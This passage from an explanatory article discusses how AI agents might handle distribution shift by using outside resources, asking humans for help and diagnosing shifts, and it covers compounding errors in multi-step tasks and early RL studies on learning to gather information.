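where ε is the largest acceptable error. If R_ext is the set of inputs that outside resources make manageable, an agent can handle R ∪ R_ext, which is at least as large as R. The researchers say openly that this is a tautology. It shows what an agent could handle with the right resources, and leaves open whether a real agent would use them correctly.

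The argument is more interesting for the cow and camel photographs, because an agent could ask the owner what the folders are for. A hospital's agent could likewise send a few unfamiliar slides to a pathologist instead of guessing.

The agent first has to recognise that it needs help. Wang and colleagues require an agent to diagnose the kind of shift, choose between several responses and check the result. Diagnosis is difficult when spurious correlations cause the failure. A model that detects collapsed lungs by looking for chest tubes may be very confident about an X-ray without a tube, and so not ask for help.

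The researchers reject the objection that scaling will solve the problem, because larger models still can't contain facts from after their training. They concede that agents introduce new failures, because a search can return the wrong document and errors can build up over several steps. They also withdraw an earlier claim that the agent approach includes everything model training can do, since choices about pre-training data, for example, shape a model before it can take any action.

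Agents also face shifts that a classifier doesn't. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) describes how a misread request can affect the choice of tool, the information the tool returns and every later decision. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds that tools change over time and that an agent's own actions can alter its environment. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and a shift lowers the success rate per step from 95% to 90%, the chance of completing the task falls from about 60% to 35%.

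Early evidence suggests that models can learn to gather information in a way that carries over to new tasks. *Connect the Dots* (2026) used RL to train Qwen3-8B on sequences of related tasks, and reports preliminary gains in kinds of environment the model was not trained on. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models learned to consult a textbook while proving mathematical theorems. This improved their performance on unrelated search and reading tasks, including a gain of 4.5 points on questions that require specialist knowledge. Models trained with passages selected by a fixed procedure did worse on the search task than before training.
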